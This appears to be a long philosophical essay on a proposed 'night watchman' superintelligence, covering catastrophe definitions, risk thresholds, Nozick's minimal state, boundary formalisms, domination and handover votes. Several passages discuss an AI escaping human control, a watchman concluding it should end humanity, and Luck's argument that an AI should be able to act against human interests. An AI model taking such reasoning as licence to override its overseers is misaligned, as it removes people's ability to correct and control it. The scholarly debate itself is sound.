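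A future can be terrible without extinction. MacAskill and Assadi imagine one in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates and tortures more people this century than would be expected to live after 2200, when things return to normal. A definition of catastrophe that requires permanent damage would exclude her example. She sees some merit in such a requirement because the case is unrealistic, but a watchman applying the drafters' definition might one day face a real case like it.

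If the list also includes vast suffering, preventing it can conflict with preventing extinction. A watchman that can prevent an endless hell only by letting humanity die out painlessly has to know which is worse. People who give strong priority to reducing suffering might choose extinction. MacAskill and Assadi consider a theory in which goodness has an upper limit, which a very happy society on Earth would nearly reach, but badness has no limit. Civilisation could reach about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, so a hell that filled them would outweigh that happy society by a factor of more than 10<sup>22</sup>. Even a tiny chance of such a hell would then make human survival bad in expectation. They treat this conclusion as a problem for the theory, but a watchman that took the theory literally could decide to end the human race to avoid that risk.

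Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe the slowest of these disasters in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over society bit by bit, without any single breakthrough in AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. As AIs replace human labour and thought, that need weakens, and so do people's formal means of control over these institutions.

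*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. A watchman could interrupt that progress, but it would have trouble deciding when. If a hospital replaces its managers with better AI ones, the patients may be delighted. Someone who has lived under corrupt officials might want AIs to run the whole country, and would not consider the result a catastrophe. To prevent gradual disempowerment, the watchman would have to forbid voluntary and popular choices because many of them together might cause it.

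A night watchman would also have to consider its own position. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might put itself at the top of the international order. A night watchman would be there by design, and its founders would have to explain why this loss of human influence doesn't count as a catastrophe.

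### How likely a disaster has to be

Even a perfect definition wouldn't tell the watchman how much risk to tolerate. Suppose Ada gives up on building a greater mind and designs an automated medical laboratory. It would save 1 million lives, but with probability p it would release something that kills all 8 billion people. If the watchman counts every life equally and compares expected deaths, it should allow the laboratory when

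p × 8,000,000,000 < 1,000,000

The break-even value of p is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. Now suppose that another trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. If the loss of their lives counts as much as the death of someone alive today, the accident's toll rises to 1,008 billion lives, and the break-even risk falls to about one in a million. At a risk of one in 100,000, Ada gets a permit if only people alive today count, but she doesn't get one for the same laboratory if future people count too.

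The choice between these figures depends partly on whether people who never exist have lost anything. But comparing expected deaths is only one way to decide. If the watchman approved 1,000 such laboratories at the break-even risk of one in 8,000, together they could save a billion lives, with about a 12% chance that one would kill everybody. Some people would accept each laboratory separately and still refuse the whole series. They might prefer a limit on total risk per century, and the watchman would then have to decide which projects to allow within it.

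Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arrived at a very different number by asking what people alive today stand to gain. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since disease, ageing and other misfortunes already kill 170,000 people a day. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligent medicine, their death rate might fall to that of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching a superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

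(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching immediately and never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best course in many of his models is to get the technology ready quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it fully. He leaves out future generations, and in his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that choosing the best date overall would require other considerations.

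The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that these omissions matter too much to postpone. He cares about future generations, and he expects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. The surgery comparison is weak here, because a patient normally accepts the risk of an operation for herself, whereas a launch would impose its risk on everyone. But a ban would also bind everyone, including dying people who would gladly take the risk. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch.

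### The deaths a watchman could prevent

Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year. Neyman's watchman would have failed disastrously if terrorists killed that many people with an engineered virus, but it has done its job when the same number die of heart disease, cancer and other ordinary causes. So the number of deaths can't be what makes something a catastrophe under this mandate. Ordinary deaths differ because nobody intends them, people expect them, and society carries on afterwards. These are reasonable grounds for treating the two cases differently, but they would be hard to explain to a 40-year-old with cancer if the watchman knew the cure.

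The drafters face a dilemma over disease. If the watchman can cure disease but has orders not to, it will let tens of millions of people die every year. If it has orders to cure disease, its mandate is no longer minimal, because it would have to reorganise much of the world's medicine and decide what counts as a disease. Many deaf people, for instance, don't regard deafness as one. The Gatekeeper leaves the sick alone, while Goertzel's nanny helps to abolish disease and involuntary death.

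Someone who favours restraint can appeal to the common belief that killing is worse than failing to save. A passer-by who ignores a drowning child behaves terribly but hasn't drowned anyone. Many consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, reject this distinction. Even people who accept it should hesitate to apply it to a watchman, because the watchman also prevents everyone else from building a superintelligence that could find the cures. The watchman is more like a guard who stays on the bank and turns rescuers back. The guard has done more than stand by, though he may have an excellent reason, such as a current that would drown them all.

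A more promising answer is for humans to develop cures with ordinary AI. Bostrom agrees that weaker or specialised AIs might produce effective anti-ageing treatments, and that this would make a longer wait for superintelligence more acceptable. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a much safer launch would expose them to about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. But he doubts that AIs just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world.

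If a watchman could immediately prevent 40 million deaths a year but left the work to human researchers who needed 15 years to catch up, the delay would lead to up to 600 million preventable deaths. Neyman's watchman would reduce this toll by allowing stronger AIs as it improved, so doctors might soon have extremely capable assistants. The Gatekeeper would allow helpers only up to a slightly subhuman level, and some cures might never be found. Bostrom worries that governments could bring about a similar outcome without any Gatekeeper, by introducing a brief pause in AI development that becomes a permanent ban.

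### Whose catastrophes count

All these calculations count only human lives. As Greaves notes, some people think early human extinction would be good overall because of the harm humans do to other species. Many more object to factory farming, and a watchman that stops genocide would allow the slaughter of billions of animals a year. If the drafters gave those animals the same protection as people, the watchman would have to close nearly every livestock farm on Earth. Leaving them out suits farmers and meat eaters, but seems monstrous to anyone who thinks a pig's suffering matters as much as a child's.

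Digital minds raise a similar problem, which Bostrom's paper on timing deliberately leaves aside. MacAskill and Assadi say the treatment and legal rights of digital minds could be locked in once human-level AI exists. A watchman would have to act before these questions were settled, because part of its job is to stop rival machines. If Ada's new mind is conscious, switching it off might be killing, and deleting a million copies might be closer to genocide. Sutton already considers it unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves.

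But counting every copy as a person would let anyone with enough computers change the watchman's decisions. Suppose a stranger copies files to create 10 billion digital people who would also die in an accident at Ada's laboratory. The number of lives at stake would rise from 8 billion to 18 billion, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 0.0125% to about 0.0056%, so Ada could lose her permit.

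In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom extends concern much further, to the "cosmic host", his name for whatever beings have the most influence over the cosmos as a whole. They might be advanced alien civilisations, gods, or the operators of a computer simulation in which we live. He thinks that such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, and that its members may have developed shared norms. He argues that a superintelligence built on Earth should respect those norms, just as a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. Caring only about humans and other life on Earth could then be both selfish and unwise.

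This is highly speculative, and nobody knows what the norms are. A drafter who tried to include them would mostly be guessing, and a government could claim cosmic approval for almost anything. Bostrom suggests that people might keep their options open until they know more, which fits a temporary watchman that blocks early claims to space. But he adds that the norms might also apply to what people do now, so waiting might not satisfy them.

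## Freedom: non-interference, rights and domination

Once a watchman has dealt with the disasters on its list, it is supposed to leave people free. Philosophers disagree about what freedom is, so the same watchman could leave people free on one view and unfree on another. Some say that people are free when nobody interferes with them. Others say that people are free when nobody violates their rights, so an officer who stops a burglar takes away no freedom that the burglar was entitled to. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, say that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will.

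### Nozick's minimal state

Neyman took his watchman's basic duties from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick's night-watchman state runs police, courts and an army to protect people from force, theft and fraud and to enforce contracts. It does not tax some citizens to help others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick thought this was the only legitimate kind of state, because any larger one violates individual rights.

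Anarchists object that even a minimal state violates rights, because it forbids anyone else from selling protection and seems to make some people pay for the protection of others. Nozick answered by describing how such a state could arise without violating anyone's rights.

1. People who have no government hire agencies to protect them.
2. Customers prefer the agency that wins its disputes, so one agency comes to dominate each territory.
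3. A few independent people still enforce their own rights. The agency forbids them to use methods it considers unreliable against its customers.
4. The ban makes it harder for the independents to defend themselves, so the agency owes them compensation. It can pay by protecting them too.
5. The agency now controls the use of force in its territory and protects everyone there, which makes it a minimal state.

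Risk is the justification for the ban in the third step. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that private enforcement exposes everyone nearby to open conflict, or at least to the fear of it. This step applies well to superintelligence, because a badly made rival ASI would endanger far more people than a badly run private court.

The first two steps don't apply nearly as well. Nozick's agency becomes dominant because people choose to hire it, whereas a superintelligence could become dominant because its builders finished first. A treaty would help, since countries, like people without a government, have no authority above them. But only governments would sign it, and many people don't regard their government as their agent.

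Compensation is also a problem. In *Minimal State*, an outline of the argument, Nozick concedes that someone who uses a method others consider risky has not necessarily done anything wrong. Ada would therefore have a claim to compensation from a watchman that forbids her to build a greater mind, but Neyman offers her none. Her machine might also have been safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* points out that Nozick never considered what the dominant agency owes to reliable competitors that it shuts down because they haven't sufficiently proven their reliability. A watchman would face this case constantly, since it is very hard to prove that a new mind is safe.

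Nozick's answer to the blueprint objection, as *Anarchy, State, and Utopia: The Aftershock* summarises it, is that anyone who seeks utopia should support the minimal state as the framework in which people are most likely to discover one. Monks, communists and gamblers could each found a community with strict rules, and anyone who disliked the rules could leave. Only people who wanted to force their utopia on others would have to give it up.

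This is an attractive picture of what a minimal mandate could protect, but it depends on people being able to leave. Neyman's watchman would stop Arden from invading Belmar without requiring either country to let its citizens out. A government could close its borders and the watchman would still protect it from its neighbours. The mandate would need to include a right to emigrate to be a framework for many utopias, and some of the governments negotiating it would refuse to include one. Unlike an ordinary minimal state, the framework itself would be impossible to leave.

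### Property and the basketball player

A state that enforces property and contracts helps decide who is rich, as Hale argued. But Nozick argued that no particular distribution is the fair one. In his view, people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received from someone who was entitled to it, once past wrongs have been put right.

Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Suppose everyone starts with whatever shares Nozick's critics consider fair, and a million fans then each pay Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play. He ends up with $250,000 and the original pattern of shares is gone, although everyone acted voluntarily. Nozick concluded that liberty upsets patterns, because to keep one the state would have to keep stopping people from spending their money as they wish, or keep taking some of it back.

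This is a good argument against a watchman that constantly adjusts everyone's wealth. But by Hale's reasoning, a guard who turns away a fan without a ticket is interfering too. Nozick doesn't count this as a loss of liberty because the fan has no right to the seat, so people have to accept his account of property before they can agree that his state leaves everyone free.

The example also does little to settle who should own things in the first place. Mack (2022), in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, reports the philosopher Hillel Steiner's point that Nozick's arguments are objections to imposing a pattern repeatedly, but not to assigning shares of nature once, at the start. The watchman's founders could therefore give every living person an equal share of the asteroids and let people trade, and Nozick's example would be no reason to object.

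On Earth, the harder question is how long a past wrong continues to support a claim. Mack recalls Nozick saying in the 1970s that he wanted an account of the "half-lives" of historical injustices. If Belmar's claim to its stolen coalfield had a half-life of 50 years, a quarter of the claim would remain after a century. Nobody has worked out how to calculate a half-life, but a watchman that protects property would have to assume one, even if only by treating every old claim as expired.

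### Who breaks the peace?

A watchman that keeps the peace has to identify who is breaking it. One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* doubted that anyone could define this rigorously, and asked what would happen if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Turning the officers back would treat Taiwan as a separate country, while letting them make arrests would treat it as part of China. Stopping whoever uses force first doesn't settle the question, because whether an arrest is aggression or law enforcement depends on whose law applies. The watchman could protect whoever governs the island in practice, which is an easy rule to apply but assumes that control creates a right to rule.

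Secession is just as difficult. Suppose 60% of voters in a province of Arden choose independence, and Arden sends troops. If the watchman stops the troops, it assumes that a provincial majority may take the other 40% out of the country, and if it lets them in, it assumes that existing states own their territory. If it disarms both sides, the province will probably leave, since Arden can't collect taxes there without some threat of force. Neyman's model for a voluntary world government is the American states, which later fought a civil war over whether any of them could leave. Countries would therefore want to know the watchman's answer before they joined such a government.

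The reader also asked who could intervene if a government began killing an ethnic group within its own borders. Neyman's watchman would stop a genocide itself, which assumes that a government's authority over its territory has limits. It is less clear what the watchman would do about brutal oppression short of genocide. Foreign armies have sometimes ended brutal regimes, as Vietnam's did when it drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979. If the watchman forbids all invasions and ignores lesser tyranny, it protects tyrants from their neighbours. It then puts the security of states above the rights of their people, whereas Nozick's minimal state exists to protect individuals. If the watchman acts against all serious oppression, it becomes the final judge of how every country treats its citizens.

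Trespass raises the same problem as the case of the farmers who settled in Arden's valley. If a rule forbids starting violence, we can't tell whether an owner who drags a squatter off his land is defending or attacking until somebody has decided whose land it is.

Nozick's work is more useful on extortion, which Neyman also wants the watchman to prevent. Nozick thought the state could prohibit some exchanges as unproductive, such as paying a blackmailer for silence, because the victim gets nothing he wouldn't have had if the blackmailer had left him alone. Neyman's example of a threat to draw pictures of Muhammad fits this description. A threat to raise tariffs usually doesn't, because the neighbour would be worse off with no trade at all. The test won't settle every case, but it is more precise than asking whether a negotiating tactic is underhanded.

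### Defining interference with mathematics

Most of these rulings depend on a prior view about who has a right to what. A few AI researchers have tried to define interference without such a view, starting from the fact that living things keep themselves separate from their surroundings. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Andrew Critch gives cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders as examples of boundaries. He wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. An AI could then respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without knowing its preferences.

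Critch's formal definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* divides the world at each moment into four parts. For Tomas the beekeeper, they would be roughly as follows.

- V, the viscera, is what is inside him, including his organs and thoughts.
- A, the active boundary, is what his inside mainly controls, such as his speech and movements.
- P, the passive boundary, is what the outside world mainly controls, such as the light reaching his eyes.
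- E, the environment, is everything else.

With a perfect boundary, the environment would affect Tomas only through P, and he would affect it only through A. Real boundaries leak. Critch calls the inward leakage infiltration, and at each step it equals

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

V′ and A′ are Tomas's viscera and actions a moment later. The formula measures how much the state of the environment helps predict them for someone who already knows V, A and P. If Tomas sees rain and stays indoors, infiltration is zero, because the rain affected him only through his eyes. Suppose instead a hidden device tosses a fair coin and stimulates his brain to make him go out or stay in. Nothing he thinks or sees predicts which he will do, but the coin toss predicts it perfectly, so infiltration is one bit.

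Some boundary crossings are harmless. When two single-celled creatures open their membranes to exchange DNA, Critch sees no violation, because each opens its membrane in accordance with its own way of making decisions. Dalrymple gives a human example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, where a patient agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. A machine that protected the patient's body without taking consent into account would prevent the operation.

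Dalrymple hopes that protecting boundaries, along with a few other simple rules, would be enough to keep humanity safe. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties) states that there is a set of features of the world's future, simple enough for humans to understand, that can feasibly be kept close to zero, and that keeping them all there makes survival very likely. *Safety First* compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which a person who knows nothing about music can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. A watchman could likewise protect people without understanding what makes their lives good. But *Safety First* also describes Dalrymple as hoping for rules that would work for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution, and warns that relying on them for decades could be risky.

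Deciding what would pierce a person's boundary also requires judgement. In a discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Dalrymple said that withholding a cure definitely wouldn't pierce it. Destroying all their food almost surely wouldn't either, which is why he would give the AI separate goals such as providing food and clean water. Sealing their house in concrete probably would, because people can normally walk out into the street, but he added that more concrete would make no difference to someone already effectively imprisoned. By that reasoning, the watchman would have less to protect in a country that already treated its citizens as prisoners.

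Dalrymple called advertising "a weak point" of the idea, because ordinary advertising, even when manipulative, reaches people through their senses in the usual way. He suggested guarding against superhuman persuasion by forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with humans at all. Neyman's watchman would struggle to follow that rule, because it is supposed to keep the peace mostly by talking.

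Somebody must also decide which boundaries count. One reader of Critch's first post pointed out that many existing boundaries are arbitrary and deserve no respect, including most software patents and some national borders. Bodily boundaries are easier to decide, but another reader asked when a fetus gets its own boundary and whether euthanasia always violates one. The same reader thought people would have to choose the boundaries of property and sovereignty according to their preferences.

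The approach therefore works best for physical safety, where people already largely agree. In *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, Dalrymple suggests that a watchman might defend everyone's boundaries, including those of aggressors. Such a watchman could separate two armies without deciding who started the fight, which is an advantage. But whichever army held the disputed land when the fighting stopped would probably keep it.

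### A master who never interferes

Even if the watchman's designers solved all these problems, the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory implies that people living under it would not be free. Pettit is the leading modern defender of the republican view, on which freedom means not being subject to domination. He compares a dominated person to a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applied this theory to superintelligence. Against a night watchman, the argument would go like this.

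1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. To dominate people is to have the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, whether or not one ever uses it.
3. Interference is arbitrary if the people affected have no effective way to control or contest it.
4. A superintelligent watchman could interfere in almost any choice.
5. The people living under it could not effectively control or contest what it did.
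6. So everyone living under it is unfree.

The second premise explains what can be wrong with having a kind master. An employee whose good-natured boss can fire her at will may still laugh at his jokes and keep her opinions to herself. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence in the same way, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will react. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a similar complaint about existing AI. The algorithms behind advertising and social media can influence people without their noticing, and those people have little power over the algorithms.

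Sparrow argues that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if the government has to justify itself to its citizens and they can stop it when they aren't convinced. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it, and they would not be able to overthrow a superintelligence.

This standard is demanding, since no single citizen can overthrow an ordinary government either. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, so it makes sense to compare domination by the watchman with the domination people already live under. Without a watchman, Arden can bomb Belmar whenever it likes, and Belmar has to be careful what it says about the coalfield. A watchman would free Belmar from Arden's domination but subject both countries to its own. Belmar might reasonably prefer that, because the watchman doesn't want its coal. But if no country was strong enough to dominate Arden before, Arden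 would be less free, even if the watchman never interfered with it.

### Accepting domination or reducing it

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this is a good reason to reject it. He points out that Sparrow's argument applies just as well to God, whom nobody could overthrow either. Anyone who would like a good God to exist must therefore reject part of the argument. This won't persuade people who would find such a God oppressive, but Luck also has an argument that doesn't depend on religion.

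Luck imagines that humanity grows rich and decadent with the help of its superintelligence, then decides to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. The aliens survive, which is clearly the better outcome, only if the AI can act against human interests to stop the attack. Luck concludes that people should want optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons. He finds some support in the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that parents can't give children adequate care and intimacy without some power to dominate them, though they should dominate them as little as possible.

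A night watchman would do well in the alien case, because preventing wars of aggression is its job. But Luck's defence requires a machine that interferes only when interfering is right. He thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, and right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette. A machine would need good moral judgement to handle the cases in between, and a minimal mandate was supposed to make such judgement unnecessary. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. His argument gives people a reason to accept a master with good values, but it doesn't show that such a master would be neutral.

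Other replies aim to reduce the domination. One is to bind the watchman with rules, since power is less arbitrary when effective rules give the people under it some control over its use. Sparrow objects that a machine that never wants to harm people could still do so, and he doubts that anyone could make it incapable of wanting to. He also wonders whether a machine with such limits would count as an agent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. A defender of the watchman might accept that the machine isn't an agent, because then the machine itself wouldn't dominate anyone, although whoever controlled it might.

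Fixed rules have a drawback, however. Sparrow warns that a machine with fixed motives may keep acting on a view of people's interests that those people no longer hold. Making the rules amendable would help, but if only the major powers can amend them, Ada and the citizens of small countries are still dominated.

Having several watchmen might also help. One reader of Neyman's proposal thought some division of labour would be essential. This reader took the research on emergent misalignment to suggest that a machine trained to be a good watchman would also pick up many other values, so governments couldn't trust it to be politically neutral. Watchmen that check one another would be harder to misuse, but Tomas would have no more control over two than over one. He would gain more if each watchman had its own territory, because he could leave a bad watchman's territory if another would let him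 in.

### Watching everyone

Even a watchman that almost never acts has to keep looking for threats, and what it learns makes interfering easier. Critch's formal approach addresses part of this problem, since it also measures information that leaks out of a person. A machine that read Tomas's thoughts directly would violate his boundary. But if his boundary is his skin, a camera in his kitchen would not violate it, because the camera records only what he does. To protect him from the camera, the drafters would have to draw the boundary around his house.

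The reader who suggested AI inspectors with erasable memories argued that these inspectors could justifiably search more widely than the police because they would enforce only one ban. Police enforce many laws, so a right to search anywhere would let them pry into every part of life. If the inspectors did remain limited to one ban, the authorities would have much less power over people than ordinary surveillance gives them.

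However, inspectors make mistakes. Suppose they check 8 billion people a year, catch all ten who are making a weapon, and wrongly report one innocent person in a million. They would report about 8,000 innocent people, and only about one report in 800 would be correct. The people wrongly reported would need a way to challenge the reports, but an inspector that had erased everything else it saw might have erased the evidence that could clear them. Keeping that evidence would make appeals easier but weaken privacy.

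Another reader mentioned work on voluntary inspections, in which biology laboratories check one another to make sure no student volunteer is doing anything dangerous. This would involve much less domination, because the laboratories agree to the checks and no central authority carries them out. But someone replied that consent doesn't help much if the weapon is cheap and easy to make, since a person making one at home can refuse to be inspected.

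## The handover: when control returns to humans, and to which humans

People might accept a watchman that dominates them if they were sure it would leave. Neyman describes his watchman as a transition and hopes that creating it would lock in almost nothing. But a temporary mandate can have permanent effects. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* looks for early choices that could easily have gone another way, and whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and change how good we should expect the future to be. The terms of a handover could meet all three conditions, because they help decide who will control the future and what those people will want.

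### Who can block the exit

Goertzel's AI Nanny must give up control within 200 years, regardless of what anyone thinks of the idea by then. A fixed deadline like this seems harder to block than any other way of ending an AI's control. But the nanny hands control to a more intelligent AI, so humans regain it only if that AI returns it to them. The nanny also controls research on its successor. If the only candidate in year 199 looks dangerous, the nanny must either hand over control anyway or break its own rule.

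The date could also change, since Goertzel would allow a relaunch, perhaps with a "more sophisticated condition for ceding control". He doesn't say who would decide this, and whoever does could renew the 200-year mandate indefinitely.

Drafters could instead end the mandate when a condition is met, for example when researchers have proved that a successor is safe. This makes more sense than a date because it fits the reason for having a watchman. But whoever judges the proof can keep the mandate from ending. If the watchman is the judge, it can always ask for one more test, and the tests might require experiments that it forbids. If a panel of humans is the judge, people who have done well under the watchman will want seats on it. The panel would also need to decide how much proof is enough. Someone who hates the watchman might accept a 1% chance of disaster, while someone who feels safe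 under it might not.

Neyman prefers a vote. A consensus of the major powers could retire his watchman, so any one of them could keep it in place. Suppose there are five powers, and each agrees to end the mandate with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is

0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33

The chance that at least three agree is the sum of the chances of exactly three, exactly four and all five:

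10(0.8<sup>3</sup>)(0.2<sup>2</sup>) + 5(0.8<sup>4</sup>)(0.2) + 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.20 + 0.41 + 0.33 = 0.94

Given the same opinions among voters, the mandate would probably survive if ending it required a unanimous vote, but would almost certainly end if a simple majority were enough.

Requiring unanimity could make the mandate permanent, because a power that benefits from the watchman has the same reason to refuse at every vote. If the powers instead formed fresh opinions before each vote, unanimity would only delay the exit, and the chance of five failures in a row would be about 14%. One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* already leaned towards having a similar machine in charge permanently, and a single government with that view and a veto could prevent the handover.

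A simple majority carries the opposite risk. Suppose the world is still dangerous, and each power has only a 0.2 chance of wanting the watchman gone, perhaps because it hopes to invade a neighbour.

| Votes needed | Chance of ending the mandate if each power agrees with probability 0.8 | Chance if each agrees with probability 0.2 | Chance of ending it at some point in ten votes at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
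| 3 of 5 | 94% | 5.8% | 45% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Four out of five looks like a decent compromise on these numbers, but the choice depends on whether one fears a permanent ruler or a war more. Drafters could also reverse the default and let the mandate lapse every 20 years unless all five powers renew it. Any one power could then end it, and if each had a 0.2 probability of wanting to, the chance of a lapse at each renewal would be 67%.

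The same arithmetic complicates an argument for sharing power. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Wiblin (2026) asked MacAskill about a group of mainly democratic countries building superintelligence together. MacAskill replied that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during this period, but that even five are unlikely all to do so. If each had an independent 20% chance, all five would turn authoritarian only 0.03% of the time, but at least one would about 67% of the time. The coalition therefore makes it much harder for a dictator to take control of the superintelligence, but if returning control to humans requires unanimity, it also makes it likely that some dictator can block the handover.

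### What the time is for

Neyman hopes that the watchman will set the stage for "something like a long reflection". MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord use this term for a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and works out what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early descriptions of it. In one, 10 billion people debate for 10,000 years, and in another the debate lasts for perhaps a million. MacAskill's main reason for wanting such a period is that people have often been confident about terrible moral views. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery even though he was brilliant and morally serious. People today are probably making equally bad mistakes, which they could carry to other stars.

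If humanity lasts a billion years, spending 10,000 of them on reflection is like spending seven hours of an 80-year life choosing a career, which seems reasonable. But the person who chooses a career lives to benefit from the choice, while about 400 generations would live and die during those 10,000 years without seeing the result, unless someone had cured ageing.

MacAskill wanted AIs to supply arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, with people making the final judgements, at least at first. He thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. A watchman that only keeps the peace suits this plan well, except in its timing. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord explains that he meant the long reflection to happen before anyone builds a superintelligence, with the help of narrower and safer tools. Whether to build one is the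 kind of choice he wanted people to think about first. Neyman would have people build it and then think, which makes sense only if rival countries are about to build one anyway.

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) has since proposed a broader goal, which he calls viatopia. A viatopia is a society on course for a future close to the best possible one, even if its members don't know what that future is. He compares it to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will help. A long reflection is one form viatopia could take, though he now thinks that with superintelligent help the reflection might not take many years.

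He also defines viatopia precisely, starting from a future so good that only one in 10,000 possible futures would be better. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of getting that future for certain. If that future is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of ending up with nothing scores 60 and qualifies, while a society that is certain to get 45 does not. Many careful people would rather live in the second society, so the definition already favours a particular attitude to risk. MacAskill offers other versions for people who think nobody can measure value this way.

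### Goods that any society could use

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill suggests that there are similar goods for whole societies:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate and so avoid war
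- the ability to benefit from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

He calls the list provisional. It would be a good guide for a watchman if the things on it really were useful to every society, but critics' objections to Rawls's version apply here too. Thomas Nagel argued in 1973 that Rawls's goods are not equally useful for every idea of a good life. They suit people with individual plans better than people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society. A farming village that values hard work and self-sufficiency can't give up the abundance of the country around it the way a monk can give away his income. Free food from automated farms would leave the villagers with nothing to sell, and their children might move to the city.

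Amartya Sen made a different objection, that the same goods do more for some people than for others. Someone who uses a wheelchair, for example, may need more money to get around as easily as someone who walks. Similarly, the same AI could help some societies more than others. An AI that learned mainly from English texts might give excellent advice on the American constitution but poor advice on the customs of a small island.

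Rawls later defended his goods as things people need as free and equal citizens. That is reasonable, but it means he can no longer claim that the goods suit everyone equally, because not everyone wants to be a free and equal citizen. MacAskill's list could be defended in a similar way. Avoiding war and catastrophe would be the easiest items to justify, since almost any society needs to survive, and abundance and technology would be the hardest.

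MacAskill adds that it would help a society steer if it kept many futures possible, encouraged people to reflect on their values, arranged debates so that better arguments win over time, and was stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. The AI researcher Wei Dai replied that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better. If a priest thinks that scripture settles a question and a utilitarian thinks that it proves nothing, they will disagree about whether a debate went well, and someone has to write the rules for it. Stability is also a mild form of lock-in. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compares his aim to the American Constitutional Convention, which locked in a way of making decisions while leaving room for experiments. That does differ from locking in the decisions themselves, but a way of making decisions still favours whoever is good at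 using it.

Another reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing a perfect society should be any better at describing a viatopia. The comparison with education partly answers this, since people can often recognise good preparation before they know what it is for. But parents disagree about what makes an education good, particularly when it might change their children's religion.

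### Could the reflection go wrong?

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the idea of a long reflection in a blog post, *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021), which *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes at length. He argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. The spread of cars would be an example. To prevent such changes for centuries, the world would need a government far more intrusive than one that only prevents nuclear wars and pandemics. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto ending it, and the regime might last forever.

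Ord says that Hanson is attacking a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill proposed to ban all new technology. They would delay only radical steps such as building a superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy. This answers the complaint about intrusiveness fairly well, but not the complaint about the veto, because people can get used to a ban on leaving the solar system too. Another reader replied to Hanson that humans are well adapted to static societies, since most of history was static compared with the last few centuries. If so, people would suffer less during the reflection, but they would also be more likely to stay in it.

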